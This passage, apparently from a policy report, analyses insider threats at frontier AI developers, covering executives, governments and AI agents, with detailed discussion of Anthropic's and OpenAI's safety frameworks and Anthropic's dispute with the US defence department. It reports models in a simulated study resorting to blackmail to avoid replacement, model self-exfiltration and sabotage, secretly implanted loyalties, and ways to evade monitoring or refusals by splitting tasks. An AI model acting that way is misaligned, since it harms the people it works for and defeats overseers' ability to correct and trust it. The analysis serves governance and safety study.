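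Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they still have to trust that the model is running on the published text. Publication also doesn't protect against changes to the weights.

### When the insider is an AI model

Developers now use "insider" for AI agents as well as people, since an agent may have login credentials and access to company code and may work unsupervised for hours, much as a new engineer would. In *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats* (2025), Anthropic researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies. Models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

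The security appendix to the EU's Code of Practice also counts sabotage by models, and their attempts to copy themselves out of the company, as insider threats. Developers who sign the Code must address these threats as well as those from human insiders. This probably explains why OpenAI lists sandboxed model execution and restricted outgoing connections under "Insider threats" in its legal framework, next to the screening of employees and contractors.

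The shared label is useful where the defences overlap, as with logs that nobody can edit. If an agent needs a second person's approval before changing production systems, neither the agent nor its user can make the change alone. OpenAI's plan to reduce standing privileges in its research systems would also limit what a stolen account, a dishonest employee or a runaway agent could reach.

A company can have strong controls on its models but weak controls on the employees who direct them. A sandbox that blocks internet access stops an agent from sending a file to an outsider, but it doesn't stop an employee from photographing the screen, and the employee may also have permission to change the sandbox. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer when an honest engineer uses it, but also makes it more useful to a dishonest one.

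A developer can therefore make a broad promise about "insider threats" while addressing only some of them. If it reports stronger insider protections, readers need to know whether it means background checks and reviews of staff activity, or better containment for agents. OpenAI had urgent reasons to work on containment after the Hugging Face incident, and much of what it has announced since then is containment work.

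Agents may also weaken an older protection against dishonest employees, the need for several people on large projects. An engineer secretly retraining a model might once have needed colleagues to prepare data, run the training and check the results, and any of them could have refused or reported the plan. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel depends on such colleagues. If agents do most of the work, fewer people see it, and whether an agent would refuse depends partly on how the company has trained it.

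Outside evaluators could fill some of this gap. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems, including training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will assess whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo might find a model with a secret loyalty to one rogue engineer, since that model would be working against OpenAI's intentions. The assessment might not cover a loyalty that the company's leaders had asked for, because the model would then be doing what its developer intended.

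## Executives and directors as decision-makers and as possible threats

In their frameworks, developers describe executives and directors mainly as the people who weigh the evidence and approve releases. They rarely plan for a chief executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty. An engineer would have to hide that work from the company, but a chief executive might only have to order it.

### Who makes the final decision

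Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the form of the final decision but left it with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. The two officials approve each report and make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release.

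Under the new version, the board learns of most decisions later but votes on some. Anthropic used to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on a decision to proceed, but now informs them "promptly" after the two officials approve the report. However, the board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges how heavily a case relies on this argument, so executives may be able to avoid the vote by making their case differently.

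OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) gives more authority to one person. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew.

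OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". This is reasonable because a group that could delay any decision could also delay an urgent safety measure, but the same rule would help a leader who wanted to avoid unwelcome advice. The main restraint is the board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

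The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on proposed changes and leadership decides, as with other decisions under the framework. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore rewrite the framework as well as apply it, unless the board intervenes.

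Some other developers involve more people in the decision. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but version 3.0 no longer names them. Microsoft leaves the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. G42 has a governance board of four senior officials, including its general counsel. A council makes it harder for one of its members to act alone, but it protects less against a chief executive who can replace the members.

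### Checks that could reach a leader

A leader can cause harm by misjudging the evidence in good faith, by breaking the framework's rules, or by deliberately misusing a model. A check that works against one of these may not work against another. For example, an executive could follow every procedure and still intend to use the model to cause harm.

| Check | Honest error | Non-compliance | Deliberate misuse by a leader |
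|---|---|---|---|
| Board review at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Only if directors learn of it and will act |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, through briefings and outside reviews | Partly | Indirectly, through its power to choose directors |
| Anonymous reporting | Partly | Yes | Only if a colleague notices |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | No | Yes | Only if the leader also breaks a procedure |
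| Outside review of Risk Reports | Yes | Partly | Only if the report contains evidence of it |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Partly | Very little, because leadership can bypass it |

The Trust is the most unusual of these bodies. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave it a right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These powers make it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer. But the Trust's independence is limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

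Anonymous reporting could reveal misconduct that never appears in a formal report. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, staff can choose who receives a complaint, and at least one of the options must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board receives quarterly updates on all complaints, substantiated or not, but the chief executive sits on the board. In March, Anthropic published a separate reporting policy with more channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

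California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on serious safety risks, and to share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. The legislators thus planned for cases in which the accused would normally help oversee the complaint.

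The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had argued for such a ban because lying about compliance would then clearly break the law, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. The ban could catch an executive who secretly ignored the framework, but not one who complied with it and misused a model in a way it doesn't cover.

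Outside review is most useful for catching weak evidence. Version 3.0 requires a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and they may publish criticisms of the company's conduct. Anthropic went beyond this minimum by letting METR (2026) review the section on automated research in its February report, although the company did not consider the threshold crossed.

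METR published a review of the report as it first received it and another that took expected corrections into account, and recommended that readers use the original. One correction concerned a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic was expected to clarify that one respondent had never directly put the chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher below 50 per cent. METR could find this problem because it concerned evidence in the report, but it would have been much less likely to discover a project that the executives had left out.

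Employees might notice such an omission, but fewer of them will now see the full report. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees get the unredacted report and the rest of the cleared staff get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic also no longer specifies that "separate" internal reviewers must comment on a draft, and says only that it will seek comprehensive internal feedback. Limiting access to the full report reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people who could challenge the executives.

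### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, shortly before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

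The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last without support from employees and investors. It also depended on executives for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The case is weaker evidence about how a board would respond to deliberate misuse. The directors gave few public details, and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Employees might have supported the board if it had shown them clear evidence that Altman planned to cause serious harm. But a board that suspects misuse may have only incomplete evidence and may have to act before it can persuade anyone else.

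### Anthropic's recommendation on insiders up to the CEO

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explicitly considered that a chief executive might be the threat. For models that could automate research on a large scale, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded insiders with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

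Anthropic's recommendation covers the use of models as well as their theft. A developer would have to consider internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public products, and possible unauthorised changes to a model. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, and strong compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring to stop people getting around it. These measures should apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as to the most privileged technical staff.

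An executive who wanted an unrestricted model might have to give a reason and get approval from someone with the authority to refuse. Engineers might need a second team's approval before retraining a model, even if company leaders ordered it. Anthropic does not prescribe these particular steps.

One weakness of the recommendation is that a chief executive who can change the usage policy may not need to circumvent it, and Anthropic doesn't specify who should control that policy. The word "unauthorized" creates a similar problem, because an executive may be the person who authorises modifications. Controls on the chief executive would therefore need a separate authority, such as the board, to approve exceptions.

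Anthropic partly addresses the second weakness in another recommendation for the same models. A developer should show that nobody has "deliberately or inadvertently" trained its models to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. This would cover a secret loyalty the chief executive had ordered, whether or not the order followed the company's procedures.

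Anthropic recommends these controls on insiders only for models that cross its threshold for automated research, not for models that can help people build chemical or biological weapons. At the weapons thresholds, its recommendations cover people who use the company's products, steal the weights or gain unauthorised access. Anthropic treats its most powerful public models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so a malicious executive might already benefit from an unrestricted version.

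### What Anthropic commits itself to

Anthropic sets out its recommendations in a table whose columns describe a threshold, Anthropic's own plan and what the whole industry should do. The passage about the chief executive is in the industry column, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to follow. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

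This argument is stronger for a pause in development than for controls on executives. A pause could make a company fall behind its competitors, while requiring the chief executive to get approval before using an unrestricted model would probably set it back much less. However, strict compartmentalisation could slow research across the company, and Anthropic treats all these controls as one package.

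The recommendation could become a commitment in either of two cases. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument "along the lines of" its recommendations. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections. In both cases, Anthropic must judge its competitors' position with incomplete information.

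Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is weaker on insiders. The company promises to reach an "eyes on everything" state, with comprehensive logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, training that conflicts with Claude's public constitution, and concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Insiders presumably include the chief executive, but Anthropic names that position in the industry recommendation and not here.

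As with ordinary staff, the logs help only if the person under suspicion can't control them or the response to an alert. Version 3.0 does not specify who would investigate an alert about the chief executive. If the alert went to a security team that the executive controls, the team might need a way to report directly to the board.

Anthropic acknowledges a broader problem with companies judging their own safety. It says its recommendations would probably be best implemented by having third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. These third parties could examine how a company restrains its chief executive without needing that person's approval. Until such oversight exists, Anthropic's executives decide how far the company follows its recommendation to restrict them.

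### How the threshold changed

The threshold is meant to identify models that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic chose fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI, where rapid progress could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power. For now Anthropic measures only AI research, and it has changed the test since February.

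| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI plausibly causes progress to double compared with the rate expected without it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The replacement test is the same, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate observed before AI contributed significantly |

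Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power and better algorithms normally combine to produce a ninefold "effective scaleup" in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain.

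The July wording can make the threshold harder to reach. In a hypothetical case where the fastest earlier rate was 12-fold a year, progress would have to reach 12 × 12, or 144-fold, even if Anthropic now expected only ninefold growth without AI. The new comparison helps to avoid attributing ordinary fast progress to automation, but it could also delay the recommended controls on insiders. Anthropic also made the threshold harder to reach by requiring, in version 3.4, that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In version 3.1, it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

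Anthropic does not think it has reached the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic argued in its February assessment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate even entry-level researchers' jobs, and therefore posed very little risk from automated research of any kind. But the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. Anthropic said that month that ruling out even the lower threshold in version 2.2 required more subjective judgements than it would like.

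By August, Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE's coverage of its new Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic also described an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best released model and that it did not plan to release.

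Ordinary customers cannot use an unreleased model, so people inside the company make up a larger share of those who could misuse it. Yet under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must add an internal model to a Risk Report only if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. A greater risk that employees or executives would use it to build a weapon does not by itself trigger this requirement. Version 3.0 had a broader rule covering significant additional risks under any of the policy's thresholds.

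The chief executive also helps decide whether the threshold has been reached, because that finding appears in a Risk Report that the chief executive must approve. An executive might reasonably reject weak evidence, but might also reject evidence to avoid restrictions, which becomes easier as the assessments become more subjective.

### Progress on monitoring insiders

Anthropic tracks its plans in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The 19 October 2026 edition lists the "eyes on everything" goal as unfinished, with a target date of 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The wording and the date had not changed since the May edition (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly cross the automated research threshold "as soon as early 2027", so even if it finishes on time, it may have little time to test the system before needing it.

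The roadmap's goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic expects to have met most of them by the time a model crosses the threshold. The public roadmap doesn't mention controls on the chief executive, though the full version may contain more about insiders. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust.

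Anthropic has built a prototype check that could make some misuse by leaders harder. It tests whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models process and produce. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault. A similar check could expose an attempt to replace an approved model with a secretly altered one. It would not help if a leader first got the altered version onto the approved list.

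Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to its models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access, including how to pay the evaluators and protect their independence. Embedded evaluators might notice projects that executives had left out of a Risk Report, especially if the executives couldn't limit what the evaluators examined or end their contract.

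Some critics think the policy does little to bind Anthropic. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so "the central principle is trust". The reviewer still expects the policy, roadmap and Risk Reports to influence the company's choices. The criticism is fair for the controls on executives, which remain a recommendation, but too strong for the policy as a whole, because the board must approve changes and Anthropic must publish them.

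### Models that refuse their developer

A model might also refuse to help a leader who wanted to misuse it. Companies mostly set rules for this in documents that describe how their models should behave, rather than in their safety frameworks. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. Anthropic notes that attempts to concentrate power this way have usually needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude's refusal to preserve some of the protection that those people provided.

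OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct about disobeying OpenAI. It has many rules on how a model should respond to a "developer", meaning a customer who builds products with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own rules take priority over that customer's instructions. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for purposes such as mass surveillance or creating weapons of mass destruction. This promise covers OpenAI's own deployments, but it mainly states what the company will allow.

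In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk partly through the Model Spec and partly through its usage policies and investigations. A company leader who wanted to use a model to influence voters would therefore face these measures instead of the framework's thresholds and safeguards.

Refusals are most useful against a leader who has only ordinary access to a model. If the chief executive asked Claude to plan an illegal takeover, Claude should decline, as it should for a customer. Citing their title would not necessarily help, because Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. The executive could divide the plan into tasks that looked innocent, or lie to Claude about their purpose. A human colleague might be easier to deceive in some cases, but harder in others because colleagues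 can talk to each other and see more of what is happening.

It is simpler for a leader who controls training to create a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's constitution does not tell Claude to prevent this by force or deception. Claude may decline to take part in something unethical, but Anthropic also wants it to accept legitimate correction and not to sabotage attempts to retrain it or shut it down. This is because training might have given the model bad judgement without anyone noticing. A model that resisted retraining whenever it distrusted its developer could be very dangerous if it was wrong.

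Anthropic limits how far Claude should go against the company's decisions. If someone inside the company tries to train Claude without proper authority, Claude's constitution allows it to withdraw its help and become passive. But a model may not be able to tell whether an order has gone through the official process, and a chief executive may be able to use that process to approve a harmful change.

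Retraining may still need colleagues who could object, unless agents do the work. Employees might also notice how the altered model behaves. Because the constitution is public, both employees and outsiders would have reason to ask what had changed if a new Claude model helped its developer with something the constitution forbids.

For a time, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the aim was to catch "egregious inconsistencies". The company stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later run also found nothing. Stopping was a reasonable way to save effort if the main concern is accidental error. The lack of findings is less reassuring about deliberate tampering, which may be rare and which a leader might hide from the existing reviews.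 The sample might also have missed a small amount of data that gave a model a secret loyalty.

The public standard also has gaps. Anthropic allows itself up to 90 days after deploying a model to publish the constitution used to train it, and it may use additional unpublished guidelines if they are consistent with the constitution. The training check initially covered only mainline models, and Anthropic planned to extend it to high-stakes internal models later. A private model that an executive ordered for internal use could therefore have fallen outside the check.

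## Governments as attackers, customers and owners

A board can dismiss a chief executive who misuses a model, but it can't remove a government that does so. Developers mostly write about governments as attackers that might steal their models or as partners to consult. They have written much less about governments that buy their models or have close ties to the companies' owners.

The table sets out what Anthropic and OpenAI provide for each part a state can play.

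| Part the state plays | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.0 | OpenAI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of weights | Untargeted state attacks at ASL-3, targeted ones at ASL-4 | SL4 recommended to the industry for new weapons and automated research | "External" adversaries, with no mention of states |
| Weapons programme that gains from a model | Named in CBRN-4 | Covered by the general term "threat actors" | Not named |
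| Partner | Notice to the US government about models that need more than ASL-2 | Advice to policymakers on weapons threats | Consultation on nuclear risk |
| Customer | Rules for trusted users, contract review | Much the same, plus a recommendation that covers users backed by top-tier states | Trust-based access |

### Stopping states from stealing a model

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, ASL-3 security had to withstand theft by state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic reserved protection against "state-level adversaries" for the next level, ASL-4. It required ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, and expected to require it at CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

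Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard and promised details in a later update. In version 3.0, it instead stopped listing controls for future levels, because it found such lists "overly rigid", and began describing the argument a developer should be able to make. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons and for models that automate research on a large scale. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to keep its ASL-3 protections and pursue "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

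SL4 may be too weak for the purpose Anthropic gives it. For automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves have the backing of "top-tier states". On RAND's scale, only SL5 is meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research might well become a target of one. Anthropic asks for "roughly" SL4, which leaves room to aim higher, but a developer that met SL4 exactly would still be exposed to such operations.

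Google also reserves its highest security level, level 4, for models that can fully automate a research team's work. It recommends level 2+ for its misuse thresholds, but that level is not meant to stop intelligence services.

OpenAI does not mention states as attackers in its security controls for High models. The phrase "external adversaries" could include a foreign intelligence service, but readers cannot tell from it how strong an attacker the controls should stop. The controls follow several established standards, including FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

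Anthropic and Google both had a reason to tie state-level security to a model's ability to do AI research. A state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a model that helps novices, but it could use one that can automate that research to build better models. This reasoning is less convincing for espionage and cyberattacks, because a state could use a stolen model for them at once. Anthropic relied on further testing to justify leaving targeted state theft out of ASL-3, but in version 2.2 of its policy it set no cyber threshold and promised only to continue its assessments.

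### Rivals under a common safety regime

In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime". Actors inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", so the security a developer needs depends partly on which potential thieves have accepted the same rules.

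Anthropic does not explain the exemption. One plausible reason is that a thief who has to apply the same safeguards as the victim adds less danger than one who can use the copy without restriction. The exemption could also spare developers from having to reach SL5.

The word "actors" most naturally refers to AI companies, but the exemption would matter most for states, since they are the most capable attackers. If two rival powers signed a treaty that made their AI companies follow Anthropic's recommendations, and each could verify that the other complied, developers in both countries could plan for the next strongest attacker, perhaps a criminal syndicate, and SL3 might be enough. If one power later left the treaty, the other's developers would have to strengthen their security quickly, and they couldn't recall any copy already stolen.

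The exemption also depends on what the regime controls. A safety regime might prevent companies from selling help with biological weapons while leaving governments free to use the same models for war or domestic surveillance. A state could then comply with the regime and still do harm with a stolen model. Anthropic expects that national regulation may be part of the regime, and wants countries to harmonise their rules. It does not say whether those rules should bind the governments that enforce them.

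### State weapons programmes

Anthropic added CBRN-4 in version 2.1, in March 2025. The threshold concerns the help a model could give "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic's examples are designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and sharply lowering technical barriers. "Moderately resourced" suggests a country that wants a serious weapons programme but lacks the best scientists. A great power with a mature programme would presumably gain less.

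METR quotes biological thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, and only Anthropic's mentions a state. The others describe novices, experts or groups by their skill and resources, and a state laboratory could meet several of those descriptions. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, whoever employs the expert.

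Anthropic moved closer to the others in version 3.0. The equivalent threshold now covers "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A state programme is still covered, so the change may matter little in practice. But Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its weapons thresholds, and nuclear weapons almost always involve a state.

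### The US government as adviser

Both companies give the US government a role in managing risk. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. If it kept such a model private or released it only to a limited extent, it expected to share evaluation details with the government instead of the public. It also planned to give its confidential list of worrying weapons capabilities to government AI safety institutes.

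The governance commitments in version 3.0 omit the promise of notice. Anthropic instead plans to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons and share recommendations with policymakers. That could help a government prepare for an attack, but the government wouldn't necessarily learn that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI gives the government its clearest role in addressing nuclear and radiological risks. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI moved these risks from the ones it tracks to a research category, because much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. If a model could significantly help someone build such a weapon, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors".

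This is sensible, since few others could judge whether a model's answer about warhead design was correct. But the government that advises OpenAI on this risk is a declared nuclear power, and OpenAI defines the nuclear danger as help that someone could use "while remaining undetected". That definition fits a terrorist group or a country hiding its work from inspectors much better than it fits a declared nuclear power improving its arsenal.

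Governments can learn from warnings about dangerous capabilities which ones they might want to use. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, described Anthropic's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching software flaws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interview, reports that officials were handling the matter across the government. A state can use a model's skill at finding flaws to defend its own systems or to break into others.

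### Governments that buy access

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists government customers among those who might misuse its models. They would deal with such a customer through the rules for trusted users, a contract review or a usage policy.

OpenAI may write "bespoke usage policies" that give trusted actors more capable models. A special version of a model for a government could count as a significant change in deployment conditions, which would bring it under the framework even if OpenAI had already assessed the underlying model. OpenAI would then have to identify plausible ways the new deployment could lead to severe harm, and a careful assessor might include harm caused by the agency that bought the model.

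OpenAI's criteria make that less likely. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so mass surveillance would not count by itself. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if it leads to a "net new" outcome, one the actor could not have achieved at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A large military could already kill thousands of people in 2021, so the test is much more useful for identifying novices who become dangerous than for states that were dangerous before.

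A government contract would probably trigger two of Anthropic's rules. First, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Version 2.2 limited this review to deployment partnerships, while version 3.0 gives them only as an example. Second, version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how a model will meet the ASL-3 standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards, which could include a government network that Anthropic cannot monitor. Both rules hold a contract to Anthropic's own policy, which has no threshold for surveillance, so the officer could approve a surveillance contract without breaking the policy.

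Anthropic comes closest to treating a government customer as a threat in its recommendation on automated research. It says developers should consider ordinary "usage of product surfaces" as well as theft, and show that such usage would not make any user much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This applies even to users backed by a leading state, a group that, taken literally, includes a defence ministry with a paid account.

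The suggested safeguards are poorly suited to government customers. Anthropic calls for protection against jailbreaks and unauthorised access, but a ministry's access is authorised, and it may not need a jailbreak if its contract has already relaxed the model's refusals. A custom version on a classified network may also not count as a product surface. The recommendation applies only to models that cross a threshold Anthropic does not think it has reached.

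Version 3.0 mentions government use in one other place. Anthropic is concerned that a widely trusted model with access to sensitive assets could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects AI companies to face this danger first, but says it may later apply to systems "deployed within government", where the government would be the potential victim. This concern would cover a model in a ministry that secretly corrupted official analysis, and might cover one that an enemy had trained to do so. It would not cover a model that helped officials spy on their opponents, since that model would be following its users' instructions.

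Even if Anthropic assessed a government's use of its models, the public might not learn the result. Anthropic may redact Risk Reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties, and its outside reviewers may not disclose national security matters. Some limits are unavoidable because governments have legitimate secrets, but they leave the public less able to check Anthropic's work on governments than its work on ordinary customers.

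### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, shows how these rules work with a powerful customer. The US military was already using Claude on classified systems when the dispute began. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report drawing on Al Jazeera and Reuters, US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

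Anthropic has Claude Gov, a version of its model for government use, and loosened its terms for national security customers. It kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Mass surveillance of foreigners would not have breached the second prohibition.

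In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect the same day, contained nothing about autonomous weapons or surveillance. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February.

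On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
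|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the court called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court rejected that explanation in its own case and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the department's order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

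The appeals court also decided that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without hostile intentions. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

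The department in effect treated Anthropic as a threat actor, using its refusals and usage terms as evidence of risk even though these are among the main ways a developer prevents misuse. The law covers the danger that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or extract data, which is close to how a security team would describe a dishonest insider.

Some of the evidence was weak. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

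Almost everything in dispute fell outside Anthropic's safety framework. The table compares the thresholds in version 3.0 with the two contractual prohibitions. Anthropic's other usage rules might also apply.

| Use by a government | Do the version 3.0 thresholds cover it? | Do the two prohibitions cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a new biological weapon | Yes | No |
| Running fully autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
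| Mass surveillance of its own citizens | No | Yes, if they are Americans |
| Mass surveillance of foreigners | No | No |
| A cyberattack on another country | No separate threshold | No |

The contract was therefore the main protection against the uses that worried Anthropic most.

A contract helps only if someone notices a breach. Suppose the department had accepted the prohibitions and an agency had then used Claude to search the private messages of millions of Americans. If the model ran on a classified network, Anthropic might not have known unless it had access to the logs or an official complained. Claude might have refused, but the agency could have split the work into searches that each looked harmless. If Anthropic had found out and ended the service, that would have been the cutoff the department says it fears.

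An "any lawful use" term would give Anthropic even less to enforce. The government would usually decide first whether its own conduct was lawful, and a court might not consider the question for years. The department has a fair argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. A developer could accept that argument and still assess what harm a government might do with its model before agreeing to sell it.

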